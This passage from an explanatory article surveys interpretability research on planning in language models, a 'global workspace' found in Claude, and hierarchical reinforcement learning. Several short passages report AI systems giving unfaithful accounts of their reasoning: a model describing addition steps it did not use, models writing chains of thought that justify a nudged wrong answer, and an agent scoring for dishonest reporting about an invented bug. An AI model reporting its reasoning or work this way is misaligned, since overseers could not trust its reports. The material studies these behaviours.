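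A simpler explanation than planning is that the "accountant" features promote "an" directly, just because the two words often occur together. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the planning features while holding all the other features fixed. The effect was much weaker, so the steps in between matter. Another simple explanation is that the model treats "an accountant" as a single long word. That is harder to believe for their second task, in which there were 5 dogs, 4 left, and the model has to continue "Now there" with "is 1". The smaller models could do the subtraction, but the result didn't affect the verb, and they wrote things like "there are 1 dog".

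As a check on a similar task, Maar and colleagues asked Google's Gemma3 27B how many keys are left if there were 7 and 4 were lost. They altered the model's activity at the question mark to favour the answer 1. It then wrote "is" 93 percent of the time and "1" 58 percent of the time. When they instead left its activity alone and added "is" to the prompt, it never wrote "1". So on this prompt, the intervention must have changed the planned number as well as the verb. The effect was much weaker on average across all the questions.

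### Rhymes in open models

Maar and colleagues also took the rhyme experiment to 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights, using a simpler method called steering. To change a rhyme from "-ing" to "-ight", they averaged a model's activations $x$ at the end of many lines with each rhyme and took the difference:

$$s = 1.5\,(\bar{x}_{\text{ight}} - \bar{x}_{\text{ing}})$$

They added this vector to the residual stream at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the newline after it. For example, after a line about a bird's wing, Gemma2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" without steering and "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" with it.

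Steering at the last word worked in every model, and in all but the weakest rhymers it produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed. To test for backward planning, the team removed the last word of the second line and had the model fill it in without seeing the first line. Given "And stood for years, enduring every", a model might still write "trick", the word that had rhymed with "brick". All the models recovered the right rhyme more often than chance, and steered lines led to the new rhyme about as reliably as ordinary lines led to the old one. Maar and colleagues conclude that this kind of planning is universal and already present in 1B-parameter models.

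Hanna and Ameisen reached a more negative conclusion about couplets in Qwen-3. When they changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to a new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, which counts as forward planning. To test for backward planning, they compared a second line written under this intervention with the original one, each without its last word. If the models had written the new line to suit the new rhyme, they should have been more likely to finish that line with it. With the intervention still in place, the models were equally likely to produce the new rhyme after either line.

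The features they traced suggest why. Qwen-3 mostly begins the second line without preparing for the rhyme. Features that signal the line is about to end then become active and direct attention back to the first line, where the model retrieves the sound it has to match. When the researchers strengthened these features early in the line, the larger models rhymed more than two tokens too soon, sometimes repeatedly, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

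Differences between the two teams' tests could explain much of the disagreement. Maar and colleagues hid the first line, so their test measures whether the words of the second line point to its rhyme at all. A line can pass even if it sets up its last word only a word or two in advance. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and compared two versions of the second, which is a stricter test of whether the model adapted the line to the new rhyme. They did find some planning over short phrases. In a few of the larger models' couplets, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". Strengthening that feature in the middle of a children's story could change "She saw a cat and started to follow it" to "She saw a cat in the night".

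Even Gemma2 9B, one of the better planners, may do much of the work late in the second line of a couplet. Maar and colleagues found two attention heads in the model that accounted for 59 to 93 percent of the steering effect in four couplets. These heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but they usually make a significant difference only near the end of the second line.

### Encoded at the line break but not used

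A model might represent the coming rhyme at the line break without using it there. Ma and Rui (2026) tested this in *Where's the Plan?* with 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion weights. They first trained linear probes to predict the rhyming word from the activity at the newline, about eight tokens before the model wrote it. Control probes trained similarly on ordinary text did no better than guessing from word frequency when predicting eight tokens ahead.

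On couplets, the newline probes did much better. In the largest model of each family, they clearly outperformed probes at the next token, where the second line begins. In Gemma-3, their advantage grew from 11 percentage points at 1B parameters to 38 at 27B. If decoding were enough to show planning, many of these models would count as planning at the line break.

The researchers then used activation patching, the method from the chess experiments that copies activity from one run into another. For instance, they might copy the activity at the newline after a line ending in "fear" into a run on a line ending in "fright". If the model uses the information stored at the newline, its next line should rhyme with "fear". The table shows the percentage of cases in which patching every layer at one position produced the new rhyme.

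| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |

Gemma-3-27B was the only one of the 14 models in which the newline affected the rhyme. When the researchers patched one layer at a time, the last word of the first line had a strong effect in the early layers but lost it around layer 30. The newline's effect rose at the same depth, to a peak of 63 percent. Five attention heads carry the rhyme from the last word to the newline, and patching that route alone produced the new rhyme 57 percent of the time. The other models continued to use the rhyme information at the last word, although several of them also encoded the rhyme at the newline.

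Hanna and Ameisen found a similar gap between what models encode and what they use when writing stories. They asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduced an animal, and trained probes to predict the animal from the models' activity at the end of the prompt. The probes did well on some models. But when the researchers replaced all the activity at that point with activity from a prompt that had led to a different animal, the model wrote the second animal less than 10 percent of the time and usually still wrote the original one.

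The negative results have limits. Ma and Rui's patching used only five pairs of prompts and one kind of task. A model could also hold copies of a plan in two places, so that changing one has little effect. Maar and colleagues found something like this in Gemma3 27B, which could still plan rhymes when they stopped later words from attending to only the last word or only the newline, but not when they blocked both.

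### How far ahead the information reaches

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, measured planning horizons without using probes, since a probe may do some of the work itself. They trained small GPT-style models on different tasks and compressed two sets of activations into short codes. Code $A$ summarises what a model computes while reading the prompt, and code $B$ summarises its final activity when it is about to write a particular later token. The mutual information between them is

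$$I(A;B)=\sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

This is zero if the codes are unrelated. If each code has two equally common values and one always determines the other, it is one bit.

On sentences from an artificial grammar, where each token depends mainly on its neighbours, the shared information fell to about a fifth of its initial value by the tenth token. It fell much less in a path-finding task, where the model read a jumbled list of connections between numbered points and had to write a route from point 1 to point 2, such as 1, 11, 8, 2. On these short routes, the model's early activity contained more information about the second intermediate point than about the first, which would make sense if the model works backward from the destination.

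Each puzzle had two correct routes and a decoy. When the model wrote one correct route, its early activity shared 7.6 times as much information with the other correct route as with the decoy. On longer routes, which the model solved only 60 percent of the time, the ratio fell to 1.45. The model therefore seems to keep some track of an alternative it doesn't use. This evidence is correlational, because Ustaomeroglu and colleagues didn't alter the early activity to see whether the later route changed. They also don't treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning.

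Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training produces so little long-range planning because backward planning is hard to learn and the training gives only a weak incentive for it. During training, the model always continues from the real text, whatever it predicted. If it predicts "a" where the text has "an", it still continues from "an", so it never has to finish a sentence it has started badly. Reinforcement learning on a model's own writing might create a stronger incentive to plan. Another approach is to train for planning directly. *Thinking into the Future* (2026) reports that training models to run several steps ahead internally before choosing a token improved their results on Sudoku and similar puzzles.

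There is less evidence on longer texts. According to *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), earlier studies have not established how far in advance a model's activity contains information about events in a story.

### Why the verdicts differ

| Study | Models | Tasks | Method | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | Articles, verbs, couplets | Weakening or strengthening features | Planning grows with size but rarely reaches far |
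| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1B to 32B | Couplets, short answers | Steering at one token | Some planning in every model |
| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6B to 70B | Couplets | Probes, then patching | Many encode the rhyme at the newline, one uses it there |
| Ustaomeroglu and colleagues | Small GPT-style models | Grammar, path-finding, ordinary text | Mutual information | The horizon depends on the task |

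These results conflict less than the papers' main claims do. The choice between steering and patching explains little of the difference, because Ma and Rui repeated their main experiment with steering and got the same pattern. Steering at the newline produced the new rhyme 85 to 95 percent of the time in Gemma-3-27B but did almost nothing in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models.

The position of the intervention matters much more. Changing the activity at the last word of the first line is a lot like changing the word itself, so it would also affect a model that improvised and looked back for the right sound only when it needed a rhyme. The newline has no sound of its own, so if changing the activity there changes the rhyme, the model must have moved information about the rhyme to that position and used it later. Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the newline had a pronounced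 effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, and Ma and Rui didn't test Gemma2 9B. The two teams therefore got closely matching results on where steering works, but they disagree about whether success at the last word should count as planning.

The studies also differ in what counts as the plan. Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to plan a particular word, while most of the rhyme tests on open models changed a whole family of rhyming words. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer models between the rhyming words "night" and "light", the probability of the chosen word changed by at most 20 percent in Gemma2 9B and 50 percent in Gemma3 27B. These models may choose a sound early and the word later.

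There is good evidence that some models choose a later word or sound in advance and use it to shape what comes before. The evidence that all models do this is much weaker, at least for rhymes. It is stronger for articles. When Maar and colleagues steered the answer to a question from "elephant" towards "whale", or between similar pairs, the balance between "an" and "a" shifted towards the article that fit the new answer in all 23 models, though this involves planning only one word ahead.

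Size alone doesn't determine whether a model uses the newline, since Gemma2 9B did and the larger Llama-3.1-70B didn't. All these models are small or old by current standards. Planning generally increased with size within a family, so the leading models may well plan further ahead, but these experiments can't show how much further.

### Plans written out in words

Many language models also plan openly, by writing out intermediate steps in a chain of thought before answering. Maar and colleagues call a plan implicit if it exists only in the model's activations and explicit if it is part of the output.

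A language model's hidden computation for each token passes through a fixed number of layers, but a plan it writes down can be as long as necessary, and the model can reread and revise it. *From Tokens to States* (2026) argues that writing plans down lets a model plan further ahead without any change to its architecture. In a chain of thought, the model can list several options, predict where each would lead and choose one. If it then acts on its choice, it meets the full definition of planning more clearly than in any of the rhyme experiments.

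Reading a model's written plan doesn't establish that the plan caused its answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. One pathway inside the model estimated that the sum was near 92, another computed that the last digit was 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. It had learned to do addition and to explain addition in separate ways. Reasoning written before an answer can have the same problem. Maar and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers nudged models towards a wrong answer, and the models often wrote a chain of thought that justified it.

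In that case, the written reasoning may be the product of a hidden plan. A reader's comment on *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of its research, compares this to how the model plans rhymes. The model settles on the answer first, as it settled on "rabbit", and then writes steps that lead there. Someone who read only the text would think the model had used those steps to reach the answer.

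Researchers therefore need to test whether a written plan affects what the model does, just as they do with a hidden plan. Because they can read the written plan, they can edit or remove it and see whether the model behaves differently. For hidden plans, such tests have succeeded mostly with single words and rhymes.

*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) compared direct answers with chains of thought and with a scratchpad, and found evidence of two separate planning abilities. Larger models and longer reasoning did not always improve planning.

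Writing out reasoning doesn't replace hidden computation either. In *Do Agents Think Deeper?*, Cui and Luo (2026) studied models that worked through research, coding and data tasks over several turns, using tools and writing out their reasoning. The researchers skipped one layer at a time and measured the effect on later predictions. In a coding task that they examined closely, skipping a middle or deep layer had little effect in the first turn but a much larger one by the fourth. This doesn't show that the layers were planning, because the written record was also growing, and those layers may have mattered more because the text was longer and more complicated.

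### Why an early word is not a manager

Choosing "rabbit" at the line break is planning over a short span, because the model represents a future action and that representation affects the words it writes before then. Evaluation is the least certain part of this planning. "Rabbit" and "habit" were both active as candidates, but the experiments don't show that the model predicted how each line would turn out and used those predictions to choose between them.

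A manager would also have to direct what other parts of the model do. The "rabbit" features influence other features, such as the ones for comparisons, but so do most features in a network. The "rabbit" features supply a target, and other parts of the model respond to it in the ways they have learned. The five heads in Gemma-3-27B have an even narrower function, which is to copy information about a sound from one position to the next.

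If one process managed all this planning, the same components should be involved in different tasks, but so far researchers have mostly found different ones. Hanna and Ameisen found separate mechanisms for articles and couplets, and describe the models' planning abilities as piecemeal. In Gemma2 9B, the heads that carry rhymes contribute little when the model plans the answer to a question. These models seem to have learned several small planning routines, each for a common situation in text, and nobody has found anything that directs the routines.

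## A shared workspace inside a language model

Planning routines could share their results through a common channel even if nothing directs them. In a transformer, the obvious candidate is the residual stream, although it is much wider than Baars's workspace. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported that training had produced something like a narrow channel within the residual stream.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) describe a shared workspace inside a language model. They worked mostly on Claude Sonnet 4.5, their own company's model, and nobody outside the company can repeat the experiments on it. However, the company published the code, and an outside team has reproduced the core results on an open model. This section is about how the model shares and uses information, not whether it is conscious.

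### Reading words the model has not written

People can usually put into words whatever is in their workspace. Gurnee and colleagues therefore looked for patterns of activity that make a model more likely to say a particular word at some point, even if it isn't about to say it. Their tool is the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of slopes, which gives the change in each output number for a small change in each input number. If $x_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $x_{\text{final},t'}$ is the stream at the last layer, at the same token or a later one, the lens for layer $\ell$ is

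$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial x_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial x_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over token positions and a thousand prompts. The average matters because a pattern can lead to a word for reasons specific to one prompt. In an invented example, a small push in one direction raises the score of "spider" by 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2 in three contexts, for an average of 0.2. A push in another direction raises it by 0.9 in one context and lowers it by 0.45 in the other two. That averages to zero, so the lens would give that direction no weight.

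To read the stream, the researchers multiply it by $J_\ell$ and then apply the model's own final step, a matrix $W_U$ that gives every token in the vocabulary a score:

$$\text{lens}(x_\ell) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell x_\ell)\right)$$

Here, norm rescales the vector. The result is a ranked list of words. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list at Claude's middle layers includes "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

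Each token has its own direction in the residual stream, called its J-lens vector. There are more of these vectors than the stream has dimensions, so a mixture of enough of them could reproduce almost any activity. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of all mixtures of only a few vectors, usually no more than 25, with no negative amounts. The same neurons carry J-space patterns and everything else at once, so the J-space isn't a group of neurons or a place in the network.

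### Swapping one concept for another

The lens only shows what is present in the stream, so the team also changed the stream's contents. They measured how much of two J-lens vectors it contained, swapped the two amounts, and left the rest of the activity alone. For example, a stream with 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant" would end up with 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant". Swapping "spider" and "ant" changed Claude's answer to the question about legs from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with an unstated middle step, similar swaps produced the answer that matched the swapped-in concept 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 percent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

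Swapping the middle step took effect at an earlier depth than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17 percent. If the vector for "spider" already contained a little of "8", so that the swap changed the answer directly, both swaps should work at the same depth. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reports his team's work on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited. His team's results were less clear on some prompts, where swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the middle step. Nanda still accepts the main finding, that models store intermediate results in a kind of working memory that the lens can partly read.

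Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the J-space is special or whether any representation of the middle step would work as well. They built a probe for each middle step without using the lens, and split it into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part typically accounted for only 10 to 15 percent of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer on 61 percent of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder changed the answer on 28 percent, but on only 6 percent when the team held the J-space part fixed, so most of the remainder's effect had gone through the J-space.

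A workspace should also make one entry available to many parts of the network. The team took prompts about the capital, language and continent of France and made the same swap in each, from "France" to "China". The answers became Beijing, Chinese and Asia. This would be hard to explain if the model kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question.

The result holds better for some categories than others. Of 192 such swaps, involving countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 gave the right new answer at normal strength and 101 did at double strength. Swaps between countries worked 42 times out of 48. Swaps between numbers never worked at normal strength. The original number was usually only weakly present in the J-space, so the model may handle small numbers elsewhere, or the lens may have the wrong directions for them.

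The J-space can also hold something unrelated to what the model is writing. The researchers asked Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the lens showed "orange" across a range of layers. When they asked Claude to work out $3^2-2$ while copying, the lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven". In the last few layers, it showed the next piece of "crookedly" instead. Claude copied the sentence and wrote nothing about fruit or arithmetic.

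### What the model can do without it

To find out what depends on the J-space, the team removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token, over a range of layers. They kept the vectors for any word the intact model was about to write, since removing those would have damaged the output directly. Over the widest range of layers, this ablation cut accuracy on the two-step questions from nearly perfect to near zero. On ordinary text, it changed next-word predictions much less at most positions, and the model's writing remained fluent.

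Performance hardly changed on multiple-choice questions, judging whether a review is positive, or finding an answer in a passage. It dropped sharply on translation, summaries, analogies and sonnets, where Sonnet 4.5 did much worse than an intact Haiku 4.5. Performance on mathematics problems dropped much less when the model could write out its steps. A written chain of thought seems to store some of what the J-space would otherwise have to hold.

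Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a division between flexible reasoning and automatic processing, and a more controlled experiment supports their interpretation. They showed Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. Claude said the language was French when asked to name it, and gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" had been in the J-space about equally often in all the tasks, so its presence there didn't mean that every part of the model used it.

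The division is less useful for predicting new cases, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet say in advance whether an arbitrary task will need the J-space. The ablation also hurt performance on trivia questions, which one might have expected to be automatic. They suggest that "automatic" in a language model could be defined as independence from the J-space, but then the claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space would be true by definition.

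### A small channel with many readers

The J-space carries workspace-like content only in a middle band of the network, from about 38 to 92 percent of the way through. The lists of words are mostly noise before this band and mainly show the next token after it. Within the band, about 25 J-lens vectors are active at a typical moment, and they never account for more than 10 percent of the variance in the stream.

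Twenty-five vectors represent fewer than 25 separate ideas, because related words appear together. When Claude read "shark", the J-space filled with words such as "whale" and "ocean". On lists of up to 80 words from one category, nearly the whole category appeared after the first few items, including words that Claude hadn't read yet. On lists of unrelated words, the J-space held only about six of the words read so far at any point, and only one or two in any single layer. So the capacity for unrelated ideas is small, and part of it comes from storing different ideas in different layers.

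The rest of the network is unusually responsive to these few patterns. Each layer's feed-forward network amplified a J-lens vector about ten times as much as a random direction, but it amplified a typical neuron's output no more than a random direction. The team also compared each neuron's input weights with J-lens vectors and with an equal number of directions from other neurons. The best match was a J-lens vector for 60 to 65 percent of neurons within the band, compared with about 15 percent in the layers before it. Anthropic's summary of the research mentions about a hundred times as many connections in some parts of the network, a different measure from the tenfold amplification.

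A small group of attention heads also copies J-space content from token to token. When the researchers disabled the 1 percent of heads that did this most strongly, 67 percent of the leading words remained in the J-space at the worst-affected layers, compared with 86 percent when they disabled random heads. In another test, they inserted a concept into the J-space and asked Claude whether it detected one. Disabling the copying heads cut the rate of correct reports from 54 to 9 percent. The heads are important for sharing information, but copying content doesn't involve deciding what it should be.

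In the *External commentary*, Butlin, Shiller and co-authors, who study possible consciousness in AI systems, raise a problem with the connectivity results. The lens selects directions for their influence on the output, so it would not be very surprising if these directions also had large effects inside the network, even if they had nothing else in common. One reply is that the lens uses the same definition in the early layers, where its vectors receive no special amplification. This reply isn't conclusive, because the lens may not work well so far from the output.

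### How a shared format could arise

Nobody designed the J-space; it emerged during training, according to Anthropic's summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026). It is already present in the base model, which has only learned to predict text, before post-training turns that model into an assistant. Gurnee and colleagues don't know how early in training it appears, whether it appears suddenly, or whether small models have one.

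The designers supplied the residual stream through which layers communicate, but training had to produce a common format within it. Nanda suggests how this could happen. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it retrieves facts about Jordan before the later text determines which ones are useful. "Basketball" might help it name his sport, predict a mention of a stadium, or do something else. It is efficient for every part of the model that produces or uses the concept to represent it the same way, much as programmers agree on a common format for data.

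Any direction would work if all the parts used it, but they have no way to coordinate. Only a few of them are active on any one training example, and gradient descent adjusts those. Nanda guesses that training favours the direction for saying "basketball". Many contexts eventually lead the model to say the word, so small adjustments towards that direction add up over training, while adjustments in other directions tend to cancel out. This would explain why a lens based on words works. It is a plausible account of how modules could come to share a workspace without a coordinator, but no experiment has tested it yet.

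Gurnee and colleagues cite work by Urbina-Rodríguez and colleagues that used a different method and also points to the middle layers. It identifies a "synergistic core" there, with more redundancy in the early and late layers. Two components are redundant if each carries the same information, and synergistic if together they carry information that neither carries alone. For example, an observer must see both coins to know whether they landed the same way up. Urbina-Rodríguez and colleagues also connect their finding to global workspace theory. The finding suggests that the model combines information in its middle layers, though a region can combine information without managing anything.

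### How closely it matches the brain's workspace

In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped turn Baars's theory into a detailed proposal about neurons, call the J-space a landmark finding. They accept several parallels with the brain: the J-space's contents can be put into words, it holds only a little at once, many circuits read from it and write to it, and the same entry can serve many computations. Deliberate reasoning depends on it and routine processing mostly doesn't. Dehaene and Naccache have an interest in their theory's success, but they also discussed drafts with Anthropic and asked for harder tests, some of which the team then ran.

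Their main doubt concerned ignition, because the early draft had shown nothing like it in Claude. In the brain, a stimulus too weak to reach the workspace causes a brief local response. When the stimulus is slightly above the threshold, activity suddenly becomes strong, lasting and widespread. Exactly at the threshold, the response is sometimes one kind and sometimes the other, with little in between.

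Gurnee and colleagues then gave Claude ambiguous inputs. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", they ended with a blend of the input vectors for two countries, $e_A$ and $e_B$:

$$(1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A$$

As $\alpha$ increased from 0 to 1, activity in the early layers moved smoothly from country B to country A. From about the start of the workspace band, activity in later layers stayed near country B and then jumped to country A. With the most ambiguous blends, the J-space usually settled on one country, and it did so at an earlier layer than the rest of the activity.

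That resembles ignition, but the rest of the activity also settled on one country by the middle of the band. Janiak and colleagues, whose earlier work the paper cites, found similar sharp boundaries in middle layers generally, so the jump may be a common feature of how these networks classify input rather than a gate at the entrance to the workspace. The jump also involves two readings of one word, whereas the brain's workspace is supposed to make unrelated contents compete.

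A second new experiment tested for that competition. Claude could keep citrus fruits and farm animals in mind together while copying a sentence, and the two appeared at the same token about as often as chance would predict. Fruit and a mental calculation appeared together only 9 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent expected by chance. The answer to the calculation still ranked among the top few words somewhere in the sentence in 72 percent of trials, down from 95 percent when the calculation was the only task. People's performance usually drops more when they do two things at once. Dehaene and Naccache conclude that the capacity is limited, but that its limits may differ from those in humans.

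They also point out that the brain's workspace probably relies on dedicated neurons with long connections, while the J-space uses the same units as the rest of the model. This makes the J-space harder to find and remove, but may not change what it can do.

The transformer's lack of recurrence is a more serious problem. Dehaene and Naccache allow that successive layers can stand in for successive moments, and that a model that reads its own output has a kind of loop. They proposed a test of memory across a gap, in which the first word of a sequence determines the last. In preliminary results, removing the J-space did more harm when other words separated the two.

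Because information flows one way through the layers, a manager late in the network could directly control only the few parts that come after it. Its output can't affect earlier layers while the model is processing the same token. Attention carries that output to later tokens, but only into layers after the one where it formed. It can reach the early layers only through a token that the model writes and then reads.

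### What decides what enters

Butlin and co-authors separate several claims that the word "workspace" tends to combine. They see strong evidence that some representations in the model have special access to reasoning and report. They are less sure that these representations form one connected system, with shared rules for entry and shared effects. A full global workspace would also have to connect specialised modules, and Gurnee and colleagues say they haven't shown any clearly separate ones.

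What enters the workspace would also need to depend on what is already there, so that the workspace can bring in different modules in turn during a complex task. This would make it close to a manager. The July paper doesn't identify the mechanism that controls entry, but it contains several clues.

Whether Claude's count of the characters it has written appears in the J-space depends on the task. Claude needs this count to break lines of text at the right width, but no numbers appeared in the J-space when it was just continuing a passage. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared at 20 positions in one passage, and Claude answered 46. Swapping the forties for the sixties in the J-space changed the answer to 65. When Claude was asked for only the first letter of the number, the same swap changed its answer from F to S. The swap had no effect on where Claude broke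 lines.

An instruction can also put something into the workspace without changing how the model represents the text itself. When the researchers told Claude to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was written in Python, "python" rose sharply in the J-space. They also used a probe on the rest of the activity. It responded to real Python, but its output hardly changed with the instruction. Nanda was surprised that such instructions work and offers no mechanism.

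This control is limited. Mentioning a concept put it into the J-space nearly as often as telling Claude to concentrate on it. Telling Claude not to think about a concept did little to keep it out. Saying that the concept was irrelevant worked much better, which suggests that Claude can keep concepts out but doesn't do so reliably when asked.

The existing contents of the J-space also seemed to matter. During a list of animals, the animal words stayed in the J-space until the list switched to colours, when a single colour was enough to clear most of them. An active process could be removing old contents. Equally, each layer could be computing a summary of the current topic, so that a new topic produces a new summary. The second explanation needs no selector, and the experiment can't rule it out.

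Training can also change what enters the workspace. The team trained Haiku 4.5 to give principled answers if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. Nobody interrupted it during the tests, but after this training, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" appeared in its J-space. Its average score for dishonest reporting fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on tests where an AI agent had invented a software bug. Removing the new words from the J-space raised the score to 0.22. The workspace's contents can therefore affect behavior in a realistic task, although here the researchers had chosen the training that put them there.

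Attention heads might control what enters the workspace, because they determine which earlier tokens supply information. Gurnee and colleagues found that J-space patterns affect what the heads copy much more than which tokens they attend to. If the workspace controlled its own input, one might expect its contents to have more influence on which tokens the heads attend to. The paper also cites research on models that process images, in which a few heads in the middle layers control where the model attends and what it reports attending to. Nobody has shown that heads of this kind control entry to the J-space.

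### Signs of top-down control

Some entries do tell later parts of the network what to do, which is more than supplying them with facts. Sonnet 4.5 worked out $(4+17)\times2+7$ without writing any steps, and the J-space contained 21, then 42, then 49. It also contained the word "doubled". The researchers changed these entries one at a time:

| Change in the J-space | New answer favoured | Why |
|---|---|---|
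| 42 to 63 | 70 | $63+7$ |
| 21 to 63 | 133 | $63\times2+7$ |
| "doubled" to "tripled" | 70 | $21\times3+7$ |
| 4 or 17 to another number | None | The first sum seems to happen elsewhere |

The entry "doubled" works like an instruction, since changing it changes the operation the network performs. But the instruction came from the multiplication sign in the prompt, and the J-space passed it on. Nothing in the experiment suggests that another process chose to double the number to serve a goal.

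An experiment in which Claude chose between two strategies comes closer to showing a manager. Claude read a record of earlier choices between A and B, ending with A, and was told that the latest result had made it happy or sad. The prompt asked it to consider whether to repeat its last choice or switch. Before Claude answered, the J-space contained words such as "repeat" after a happy result and "switch" after a sad one. Swapping these words reversed its choice in both directions. One would expect a manager to write entries like these, because they select an action based on how well the last one worked. However, the prompt had named both strategies, the task needed only one decision, and the experiment didn't identify what wrote the entries.

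Deliberately avoiding an answer also seems to need control. The team gave Claude descriptions that implied a concept, such as a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and asked it to name either the country or a different one. Removing "France" from the early part of the workspace band hardly affected Claude's ability to name France when asked for the country. But when Claude was supposed to name a different country, it said France about five times as often as before. Dehaene and Naccache compare this to how the prefrontal cortex suppresses a habitual response.

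Like the patients with prefrontal damage, the model may have lost only its record of what to avoid, not a supervisor. The ablation shows that avoiding "France" requires an early entry for "France". It does not show whether one process uses that entry to hold the answer back or many small circuits each make the word a little less likely.

The lens might also miss a manager's instructions because it lists only single tokens. It can show "spider", "legs" and "eight", but not how they are related, and an instruction such as "finish this step before starting that one" depends on the relation between its parts. Gurnee and colleagues have an experimental version of the lens that handles longer words and names. Using it to replace "Tchaikovsky" with "Beethoven" changed the nationality the model gave for a composer from Russian to German. Reading the order of steps in a plan would be considerably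 harder.

A manager would also need to notice when something goes wrong and respond. When the model was told not to think about a concept, "damn" appeared in the J-space in 82 percent of trials and words beginning with "fail" in 93 percent. In the base model, the figures were 30 and 17 percent, so most of this came from post-training, after the workspace had formed. The model failed to suppress the concept in nearly every trial, so the words might be a response to that failure or just to the instruction.

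In another experiment, the researchers wrote the start of Claude's answer so that it chose the option Claude had previously rejected. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the J-space straight afterwards, but Claude still argued for the option in 88 percent of cases. A sign of conflict in the workspace, where many parts of the network could read it, was therefore not enough to change what the model did next. When the researchers started the answer with a factual error or a choice that plainly didn't suit the person described, Claude corrected the mistake or stopped in nearly every case.

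## Whether training produces a manager over subgoals

Training keeps whatever improves a network's score, so a manager is most likely to develop where it helps. It should help most on long tasks that break down into subgoals, intermediate targets that each take many elementary actions to reach.

### How subgoals shrink a search

Suppose that a robot has to make 20 moves and has four options for each. The number of possible sequences is

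$$4^{20} = 1{,}099{,}511{,}627{,}776$$

or about 1.1 trillion. Now suppose that the robot already knows how to reach five different places, that each trip takes five moves, and that the task needs four trips. A manager that chooses only the destinations has $5^4 = 625$ plans to consider. At one attempt per second, the robot could try all 625 in about ten minutes, while the full set of sequences would take it about 35,000 years.

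The robot first has to learn the five skills, but even a separate exhaustive search for each would take only 5,120 attempts, because there are $4^5 = 1{,}024$ sequences of five moves. The bigger problem is that the 625 plans are a minute fraction of the trillion possible routes. The manager's success depends on its subgoals, because if the right route doesn't pass through the five places in some order, the manager can't find it, however long it searches.

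Subgoals also make it easier to learn from a reward that comes only at the end. The learner has to work out which of its decisions led to the reward, and with a manager it has four decisions to consider instead of 20.

A manager has these advantages only during learning, though, because a network without one earns the same reward if it learns the right 20 moves.

### Managers that designers built in

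Researchers have tried for decades to get these advantages by supplying the manager themselves. In 1993, Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton proposed feudal reinforcement learning, with several levels of managers. In a maze, the top manager might choose which quarter to go to, a manager below it a smaller region, and the lowest level the individual steps. Each manager rewards the level below for carrying out its order, even if the order was bad. The lower level can then learn its job before the upper level has learned which orders to give. In 2017, researchers at DeepMind built a neural version with one manager and one worker. The manager learned which orders to give, but the designers had assigned it that role.

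The field's standard vocabulary comes from Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh, who in 1999 defined an option as a skill with three parts: a rule for where it can start, a rule for choosing actions, and a rule for when to stop. Pierre-Luc Bacon, Jean Harb and Precup introduced the option-critic in 2017. It learns the last two rules from reward, along with a manager that picks the options. The designers specify only the number of options.

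*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) reports that such methods tend to fail in practice and often produce degenerate options. In one kind of failure, a single option learns the whole task, leaving the manager nothing to choose. In another, every option stops after one step, so the manager still has to choose each elementary move.

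A little algebra explains the second failure. Let $Q(s,o)$ be the reward that the system expects if it continues with option $o$ in situation $s$, and $V(s)$ the reward it expects if the manager chooses again. A manager that always picks the best option has

$$V(s) = \max_{o'} Q(s,o') \ge Q(s,o)$$

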